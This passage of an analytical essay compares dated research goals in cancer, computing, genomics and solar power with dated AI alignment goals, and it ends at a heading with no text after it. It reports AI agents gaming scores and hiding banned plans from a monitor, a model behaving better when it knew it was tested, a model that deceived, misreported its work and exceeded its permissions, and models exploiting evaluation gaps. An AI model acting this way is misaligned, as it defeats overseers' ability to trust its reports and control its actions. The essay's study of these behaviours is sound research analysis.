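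The National Cancer Institute had $1.56 billion for fiscal 1990, 71% of the $2.2 billion it wanted. Supporters of the funding explanation can cite this shortfall, but the share was about what the genome project received in its worst year and far more than fusion got. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found that publications on cancer rose closely in line with the institute's funding from 1950 onwards, but that the number of new cancer drugs approved each year did not rise with them until the mid-1980s.

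McNamee and Ledley explain the delay by the age of the underlying research. For each type of drug, they used the number of publications to estimate when research began to grow quickly and when that growth slowed. The first targeted or biological drug was approved on average 44 years after the first point and 14 years after the second. On that average, research that began to grow quickly in 1971 would have produced its first drug in 2015. Counting papers is a crude way to measure whether a method works, and they could locate both points only in hindsight. Still, the result fits the view that money can't speed up a program much until it has a method.

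Progress within the program varied in the same way. Doctors had effective drugs for the main childhood cancers, and death rates from these cancers fell by about half after the 1970s. But children accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 American cancer deaths in 1993, so the decline hardly changed the total.

The program also had several possible routes to fewer deaths (surgery, radiation, drugs, screening and prevention), and each advance was worth having even if the final goal was far off. Both features should have helped, but some of the intermediate rewards were misleading. In a 1975 progress report the institute's director, Frank Rauscher, emphasised early detection and five-year survival, neither of which guarantees fewer deaths. If doctors find a tumour two years sooner but the patient still dies on the same date, recorded survival rises by two years. Experts later reviewed 506 very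 small breast lesions found in the screening program that Rauscher praised, and decided that 66 were not cancer. Almost all of the women with those 66 lesions had already been treated, usually with a mastectomy.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer, with many processors working in parallel, that would solve problems by logical inference. According to the San José State University account of the project, the computers were also meant to work out what a user wanted and then do it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the spending at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 engineers.

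The project had steady support and ran for its full term, but it had no method for achieving its most ambitious aim and no clear test of success. Shapiro (1992), in an evaluation written as the project ended, quotes goals such as developing systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade" and raising Japan's prestige, but no one could say exactly when a program had achieved either.

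As a result, people could look at the same machines and disagree about whether the project had succeeded. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the project's parallel computing and its use of logic to design hardware and software together. But the New York Times described the project as fizzling out, and quoted the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as saying that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The machines did fall short of the computer that the planners had described.

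Japan's Fifth Generation project is also a test of the shared-schedule explanation. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the plan the most valuable part. Its makers had gathered the country's leading experts, built a consensus about the future and distributed the result to industry. American chip companies did much the same ten years later, but their roadmap coordinated improvements to products its readers already sold.

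### The $1,000 genome

In 2004, a year after the Human Genome Project ended, NHGRI began funding research to cut the price of sequencing one person's genome to $1,000. NHGRI estimated that sequencing a genome with Sanger's method then cost about $10 million, and it set a five-year goal of $100,000. Another hundredfold fall at the same pace would bring the price to $1,000 in 2014.

The program ended in 2014, according to NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*. In January of that year, Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, announced "the World's First $1,000 Genome" (Illumina, 2014). So sequencing reached the target price on schedule, at least by the company's account.

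The Genetic Literacy Project's *The $1000 human genome* (2014) explains that the new system consisted of ten machines, sold only as a set for $10 million, and that the $1,000 price assumed 18,000 genomes a year. Chemicals alone accounted for $797 of the $1,000. Spread over four years, the machines add about $140 per genome at 18,000 genomes a year, but about $1,400 at 1,800 a year. Sceptics quoted in the medical-device trade magazine MD+DI (2014) argued that only a few very busy centres could reach the advertised price. The goal had not specified how many genomes the buyer would need to sequence.

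This program started with a working method only in the sense that laboratories could already sequence a genome in 2004, at a known price that the program aimed to lower. NHGRI paid for new technologies that would replace the methods those laboratories used.

### SunShot

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) started the SunShot Initiative in 2011 to make solar electricity competitive without subsidies by 2020. This meant cutting prices by about 75% for homes, businesses and large power plants (DOE, *The SunShot Goals*, 2018). For large plants, the target was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, down from about 28 cents (DOE, *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade*). In 2017, the department announced that the industry had reached this target three years early (DOE, *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved*).

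The test for SunShot's price goal was unusually precise. Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* explains that the Department of Energy left out subsidies and calculated the price for the average climate of Kansas City, so a low price achieved only in a desert would not have met the goal.

Smaller solar systems did less well than utility-scale ones. Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early* reports that businesses and homes later got separate price goals of about 7 and 9 cents. In 2017 they were still paying 11 and 16 cents. The panels are much the same in all three markets, and all eight features would have suggested similar progress. Progress probably differed because home installers face a new roof and a new customer each time. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar system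 had not fallen as fast as the price of panels.

It's also doubtful that the target for large plants had much to do with the result. Using data that ended in 2009, two years before SunShot began, Nagy and colleagues projected that solar electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. They noted that industrial systems usually cost about two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents for large plants. SunShot's target was therefore less ambitious than the existing trend. However, the projection for home systems looked far too optimistic, and such calculations depend on assumptions about sunshine and interest rates that may differ.

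### Hits and misses

| Feature | Cancer deaths | Fifth Generation | $1,000 genome | SunShot, large plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working method | For some cancers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable test | From the 1980s | No | Yes, but loose | Yes |
| Repeated units | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short trials | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Funding as planned | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly industry's own money |
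| Intermediate rewards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed goal | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Outcome* | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Reached, for large centres* | *Reached early* |

A working method and repeated units predict all four outcomes, and short trials predict them nearly as well. Each of the other features appears in at least one program that missed its goal. The Fifth Generation project received its funding and did not change its goal. The cancer program had substitutes, intermediate rewards and, by the 1980s, a number to measure progress against.

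Four more cases are still very few, and as before, whoever scores them knows how they ended. Two of them add little new evidence, since DNA sequencing and solar panels both appear in the price data, and the $1,000 genome continued the work of the genome project. The cancer program and the Fifth Generation project are more independent tests. A sceptic could also say that these two failed because their goals were too ambitious. That is true, but it is hard to tell in advance that a goal is too ambitious without asking whether anyone has a method for reaching it.

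### Which features survive

The feature with the strongest evidence is having a working method at the start. It fits all seven programs and explains differences within them, such as early success with ordinary DNA and childhood cancers but long delays with DNA repeats and most adult cancers. The method need not be the one that finishes the job, but someone must already be able to do the task, however slowly or expensively.

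Repeated, interchangeable units matter almost as much as a working method. Nuclear plants had a method but little repetition, and their schedules slipped. Work on the DNA repeats also slipped, because there were many similar stretches to assemble but no way to assemble them. A program seems to need both features, and the price studies suggest that when it has them, planners can often predict its dates a decade ahead to within a few years.

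Short trials probably help, but they occur so often alongside repeated units that their separate effect is unclear, and the record of information technology is evidence against such an effect. Funding seems necessary but not sufficient. No program could have kept ERDA's schedule on 29% of the money, and the Fifth Generation project fell short even though it received its funding.

The case that early results and substitutes help schedules hold is weaker. Useful early results can help a program keep its sponsors, as they probably did for the genome project, but they didn't make the cancer goal achievable. Substitutes seem to help only when they already work, as the chip industry's did.

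A measurable test and a fixed goal don't predict whether a schedule will hold. Fusion had both for twenty years, and its schedules still slipped. They are still useful, because without them a program like the Fifth Generation project can end with its evaluators unable to agree on whether it succeeded.

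## Dated goals in AI alignment research and what became of them

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Engineers train a modern AI model on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and its behaviour can surprise them. A common correction is to have people rate the model's answers and train it to give more of the kind they prefer, but this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Many organisations have published alignment agendas for the time when people no longer can, but few include dates. The table lists four dated goals.

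| Goal | Set in | Due | Test of success | Resources promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Convince researchers in the field | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 |
| ARIA: show that AI with mathematical safety guarantees can beat existing practice | February 2024 | End of 2027 | A demonstration in at least one narrow field | £59 million |
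| Anthropic: detect most problems in a model by examining its internals | April 2025 | 2027 | None | No figure |
| Anthropic: uphold "Claude's Constitution" | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Carry out listed checks and publish the findings | No figure |

### Four years to align superintelligence

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team's goal, as stated in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team. Its computing power would be "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

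OpenAI's team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to do the rest of the alignment work. To trust such a system, the team first needed a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. OpenAI attached no dates to these steps, so outsiders had no milestone to check before July 2027.

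OpenAI put its test of success in a footnote. Solving the problem would include providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". This at least leaves the verdict to outsiders, but OpenAI did not specify whom it had to convince, or how many.

The promise of computing power was also weaker than it sounds, because it covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold in four years, the team's share would fall to 2%.

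OpenAI's Superalignment team did not receive the computing power it was promised, according to Fortune (2024), which cites half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, relaying a TechCrunch report, links the team's failure to do its job to the lack of computing power.

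The deadline is still ahead, and OpenAI could in principle meet it because it had expected many of its teams to contribute, but the group responsible for the goal no longer exists.

The fusion plan and OpenAI's plan each depended on a resource that the researchers did not get. ERDA needed Congress to vote the money, while OpenAI's managers only had to allocate the company's own computers. The shortage may excuse OpenAI's researchers, but not the company, which promised the computing power and controlled the supply. The shortage also doesn't show that four years was a sound estimate. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent system and that finding one would take new breakthroughs.

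### Reading a model's internals by 2027

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a goal for interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

A model is a network of simple units called neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that each match a single concept, called a feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

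Researchers have also traced some of the circuits that connect features. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". Working by hand, researchers had found only a small number of circuits by April 2025, and Amodei expected a model to have millions.

It is hard to say what would count as reaching the goal, because nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing how many there are. Anthropic had tried to get around this by having a "red team" put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and asking several "blue teams" to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws, such an exercise would produce a percentage, but Amodei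 set no target percentage, and flaws that people plant may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

The essay also gives a forecast, which is later than the target. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two dates are compatible, because detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is a more modest aim. But the target seems to be based on when he thinks people will need the tools. He thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and worried that interpretability would not be ready. OpenAI was in a similar hurry in 2023 because it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. ERDA, by contrast, set its fusion dates by working forward from existing machines.

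Anthropic has since set less ambitious dated goals for interpretability. In February 2026 it committed to using the methods to reveal something that behavioural tests alone did not, but had only moderate confidence that it would manage this by October. By then the methods had become an important part of how it assessed new models, and evidence from them appeared in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Their use in these assessments doesn't show how many problems they miss.

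### Safeguarded AI changes its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government-funded agency for risky research, has the most detailed plan of the four. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that ordinary safety tests can reveal problems, but that passing them gives little assurance. He wanted mathematical proof instead, at least for AI with a well-defined job such as balancing an electricity grid.

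In his scheme, AI models would help engineers describe the grid mathematically and set a limit on the acceptable chance of harm. Other AI models would search for a proof that the system controlling the grid stays within that limit. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a simple program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to audit the description of the grid, because a proof based on a wrong description would not show that the real grid is safe.

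Dalrymple promised to end the program with "a compelling proof-of-concept demonstration, in at least one narrow domain". The demonstration would have to show AI that was better and more robust than existing operations, in a use worth billions of pounds.

The idea that a believable schedule changes what people do also appears in his argument for the research, which relied partly on how long it would take. Using a simplified model of AI developers' choices, he estimated that they currently expected this route to safe AI to take about 30 years, too long for any of them to wait while rivals continued. A successful program might cut their estimate to 13 years and the actual time to 10, at which point it could be rational for them to cooperate.

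The work had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA (2025) planned the machine-learning part in two phases. It first offered grants to up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would then work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027 and report against technical milestones, which the applicants would propose and ARIA would help to refine.

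The second phase never began. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says he had told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select no team, and one of them asked why they didn't just stop. Commercial AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought these models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop.

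That explanation is reasonable but perhaps incomplete. Dalrymple's original plan listed as an open question whether the program would attract strong enough participants for this part of the work. He does not discuss the applicants' quality in the interview, so it is hard to tell how much it mattered.

According to the program's own page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The agency had hoped to show that developers could release powerful AI only behind safeguards, but AI had advanced so quickly that it now considered this disproved. It replaced the planned second phase with a call for proposals, which it reviews in quarterly batches.

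Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026 she published a new version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million meant for machine learning went instead to the mathematical tools, which AI systems would use to write software and prove it correct. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on Dalrymple's scheme had become less likely, and made society's resilience the main aim. Success, in the narrow sense, now means "credible proof points" that the methods work on consequential systems.

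ARIA kept the program's end date of late 2027 but changed its scope, and it was open about the change and its reasons. If commercial models do supply the missing abilities, the people who might have used the original system lose little. But the reason was unusual, because the faster progress was in the technology that the program was meant to make safe. Genome planners, by contrast, could revise their goals because parts of their own work had gone faster than expected.

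### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic hopes the dates will be a "forcing function" that gets its departments to work together, which is the shared-schedule explanation applied inside one company. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals.

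| Goal | First target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met |
| First phase of a study of isolated computer networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
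| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

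Six of these dates had passed by 19 October. By its own account, Anthropic had met five of the six goals, one of them after postponing it by four and a half months, but had not met the only goal on the roadmap that it had labelled "Alignment".

Some of the five goals were easy. One required Anthropic to write a report within six weeks. Automating the search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, was a harder research problem, and Anthropic finished it almost three months early. The company had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks and wanted an automated system that could do at least as well as all of them together. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of its filters against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged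 the comparison itself, and as of October it had not published the details. The goal also concerns preventing people from misusing a model, which is a different problem from whether the model itself behaves as intended.

The alignment goal concerned the document that Anthropic calls Claude's Constitution, which describes the principles it wants its models to follow. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the archive of retired goals, preserves what the company undertook to do:

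- keep the public version of the document up to date
- check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the document
- assess its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability, and publish the findings
- thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are safe, probably by seeing whether its assessments catch models that it has deliberately misaligned

Anthropic reported that it had done the first and third. It ran the data check for a while but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had tested its arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, it retired the whole goal while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment.

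Dropping the data check seems fair if it added nothing. But the check covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, so a clean result can't rule out those it would miss. The shortfall in testing is more serious. Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of its assessments that didn't involve interpretability, though it had warned that its tests so far were too limited to be thorough. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it gave no reason for doing less testing than it had intended.

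Even if Anthropic had met the goal in full, this would have shown only that it carried out certain checks, whatever they found. Anthropic wants serious violations of the Constitution in ordinary use to be rare, or to happen only when someone deliberately breaks the safeguards. It described this as a long-term goal and set no date for it.

Outsiders disagree about how much the roadmap binds the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals once its models can automate research to a specified degree. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" instead of commitments, and doubts that the company's commitments bind it either. So far Anthropic has recorded its changes and given reasons for most of them, which lets others judge it, but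 it could still retire any goal.

### Dates for automated researchers

OpenAI set two newer goals in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

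These two goals measure research capability, not alignment. A system could meet both and still pursue aims that nobody intended. They relate to alignment because the Superalignment team wanted to use an automated researcher for its own work. But that team's plan mostly concerned making sure such a researcher could be trusted, and neither of the new goals includes that.

The next table applies the four questions for judging a schedule to all six goals.

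| Goal | Met its date? | Delivered its scope? | Cost | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Due July 2027 | No | Less computing power than promised, by press accounts | Team dissolved in 2024 |
| Interpretability | Due in 2027 | In use, but reliability unknown | Unknown | A smaller goal in the 2026 roadmap |
| Safeguarded AI | Due at the end of 2027 | Too early to judge | £18 million of £59 million moved | Scope changed, date kept |
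| Claude's Constitution | No | Partly | Unknown | Reworded in July 2026, retired in October |
| Research intern | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unknown | No |
| Automated researcher | Due March 2028 | Too early to judge | Unknown | No |

The July rewording in the fourth row was small, but it favoured Anthropic. The company had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be later.

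None of the four alignment goals has yet reached its target date unchanged. Three of the dates have not yet passed, so this conclusion is preliminary, and the interpretability goal has never been formally withdrawn. But anyone who planned their work around OpenAI's date in 2023 would have had to start again within a year.

### Agendas without dates

Most alignment agendas avoid this problem because they set no dates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) details how the company might prevent misuse and misalignment, but not when it expects the methods to be ready. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Its alignment team sketches such arguments, looks for steps that nobody can yet justify, and offers them to other researchers as problems to solve. The work has funding, including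 $7.5 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, a fund the institute created, but no date by which the argument should be complete.

Alignment researchers have good reasons to leave dates out of their goals. First, nobody knows how long the research will take. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its moderate confidence about the automated search for jailbreaks, which was then at an early stage. Second, alignment has to be ready before AI reaches a certain level of ability, and nobody knows when that will be, so a laboratory could finish on its chosen date and still be too late. DeepMind's paper treats very capable AI by 2030 as plausible, and therefore favours measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever they need them.

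Dated goals can also lead researchers to favor work that is easy to schedule. A company can much more safely promise to publish an assessment by October than promise that its models will pass one. A program firmly committed to its original milestones would also have found it harder to change course as ARIA did, whether or not the change was wise.

Developers can tie a safeguard to an event instead of a date. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once its AI could do a specified amount of AI research. This approach keeps the safeguard and the event in the right order however fast AI improves, provided someone can tell when the event has happened, which is less clear than when a date has passed. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was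 getting hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

Nobody can say that a research agenda is late if it has no dates. That is comfortable for the people working on it, but it hides any growing gap between alignment and the rest of AI. OpenAI has said it wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can check then whether it has one, but they would have no way to tell whether an undated plan to make that researcher trustworthy had fallen behind.

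Agendas without dates are also less useful to funders. ERDA's five budgets for fusion may have been wrong, but they gave Congress an estimate of how much sooner a reactor would come if it paid more. A government deciding whether to double its spending on alignment can learn from an undated agenda which problems researchers would work on, but not what it would gain by paying them to start now.

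## Which of these features alignment research shares

Alignment research consists of two programs that score differently on the eight features. The first corrects failures that people can already recognise in current models, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. The second has to make AI systems trustworthy once they are more capable than the people overseeing them. The scores below are judgements, as are the comparisons with genomes, reactors and chips. Alignment researchers mostly don't draw these comparisons themselves.

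| Feature | Known failures in current models | Systems more capable than their overseers |
|---|---|---|
| A working method at the start | Yes, though the fixes are partial | No |
| An agreed, measurable test | Partly, and it is getting weaker | No |
| Work made of many repeated units | Partly | Unclear |
| Short trials | Yes | Probably not |
| Funding delivered as planned | Unclear | Not in the best-documented case |
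| Rewards for each intermediate step | Yes, where customers notice | Few |
| Substitutes when one route fails | Partly | On paper |
| A goal that stays fixed | No | No |

The middle column looks much like the genome project, and the right-hand column looks like fusion. How worried we should be about the right-hand column depends mostly on how much of the work in the middle column carries over to the right-hand one.

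### Ten failures and 1,601 proposed fixes

The best evidence for the genome comparison comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they picked a small open model that showed it and had five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to train the failure out of the model.

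The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts. It then proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents saw the scores but never the test questions.

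For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. If a model makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its combined score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

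The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had no information about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every failure. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Still, the agents were cheap. Five of them cost about $960 for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, not counting the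 graphics processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

This resembles sequencing in the late 1990s, because the workers are interchangeable, a trial takes less than an hour, and anyone can buy more workers and trials. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

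But fixes to a model may not add up the way sequenced bases of DNA do. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, so Sonnet had to work on all ten failures at once and discard any solution that made one of them worse. The genome project's planners also knew they had about 3 billion bases to read, whereas nobody has a list of all the ways a model can go wrong. The agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and some failures may be too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them.

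The agents also cheated. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might have had more success. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which counts against a plan that depends on running many agents at once.

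### No method yet for the harder problem

Each of those fixes relied on a benchmark that distinguished good behaviour from bad. People who expect alignment to progress as fusion did doubt that such benchmarks will exist for the systems that matter most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humans, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. ERDA's engineers would have faced a similar constraint if they had been allowed only one attempt at a full-size reactor.

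A more modest argument does not assume that an AI wants to overpower anyone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which each generation of AI does the research needed to align the next. The chain could break because an AI sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a solution, though in that case everyone would at least know. They are more concerned that the research will look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then go ahead, wrongly confident that the next model was safe.

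They expect such errors because much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter. A benchmark can't settle that question, and people who have no better way to judge an AI's answer may accept it because it sounds right. On this view, alignment is in a worse position than fusion, where it is easy to tell whether a reactor produces electricity.

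Fusion also showed that some problems appear only at higher power. Experimenters did not learn how badly strong heating would affect confinement until they had the beams to try it. Something similar may have happened with Anthropic's models in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7% when the line was added.

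Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. The new result comes from only a couple of days' work on one kind of task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a behaviour that could mislead testers became much stronger between two versions of the same model, and tests of the older version would have given little warning.

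The main reply to Yudkowsky is that researchers can still learn a great deal from weaker systems. In a 2022 response to him, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that there will be a first critical attempt, but argued that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. The automated experiment partly supports this reply, because its fixes carried over to larger models and a weaker model improved a stronger one. But the two Claude models were nearly equal, at 156 and 158 on a common index of capability. Chen and colleagues also warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

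The parts of the human genome that the genome project left unfinished may be a better guide to alignment research than fusion is. Sanger's method read ordinary DNA faster and more cheaply every year, but finishing more of it brought the centres no closer to assembling the long repeats. Progress on deception in small models could similarly bring researchers no closer to handling deception that overseers can't recognise. Or it could prepare them for it, as practice on yeast prepared the centres for the human genome. We can't tell which from the experiments so far, because the overseers in them could still recognise the failures.

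### Feedback from each model, and customers who notice

The comparison with semiconductors is more hopeful. AI companies release new models every few months and can study how each one behaves before they build the next. They also sell to businesses that want a reliable product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was also better at staying within the limits of its instructions.

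OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but held it back over safety concerns. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the work it had permission to do without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

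OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It planned to train the underlying model further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November. The feedback was quick, with less than two months between the cancelled launch and the next model. Because OpenAI shelved the release over its own alignment tests, the case is also good evidence that internal tests can constrain a developer with a lot of money at stake.

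Alignment research differs from chipmaking in that a new model can be more capable without being better aligned. Each new generation of chips was denser than the last, because density defined a generation. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, was more persistent than its predecessor but less honest.

OpenAI also wrote the tests, ran them and decided what counted as passing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The chip roadmap's committee, by contrast, did not count a generation as reached until a second company was moving into production.

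Independent figures suggest that customers don't enforce a common standard. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range shows that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour, but that a leading company can still sell a model that does it more than half the time.

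Investors don't seem to demand much either. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion. The day before, a statement led by the Center for AI Safety had criticised the risks the company was taking, according to the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Chipmakers' customers could see whether a chip was faster. People who buy an AI model or an AI company's shares can see whether the model does useful work, but a rare failure that appears only in powerful systems may not affect any sales until it happens.

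### What a passed test is worth

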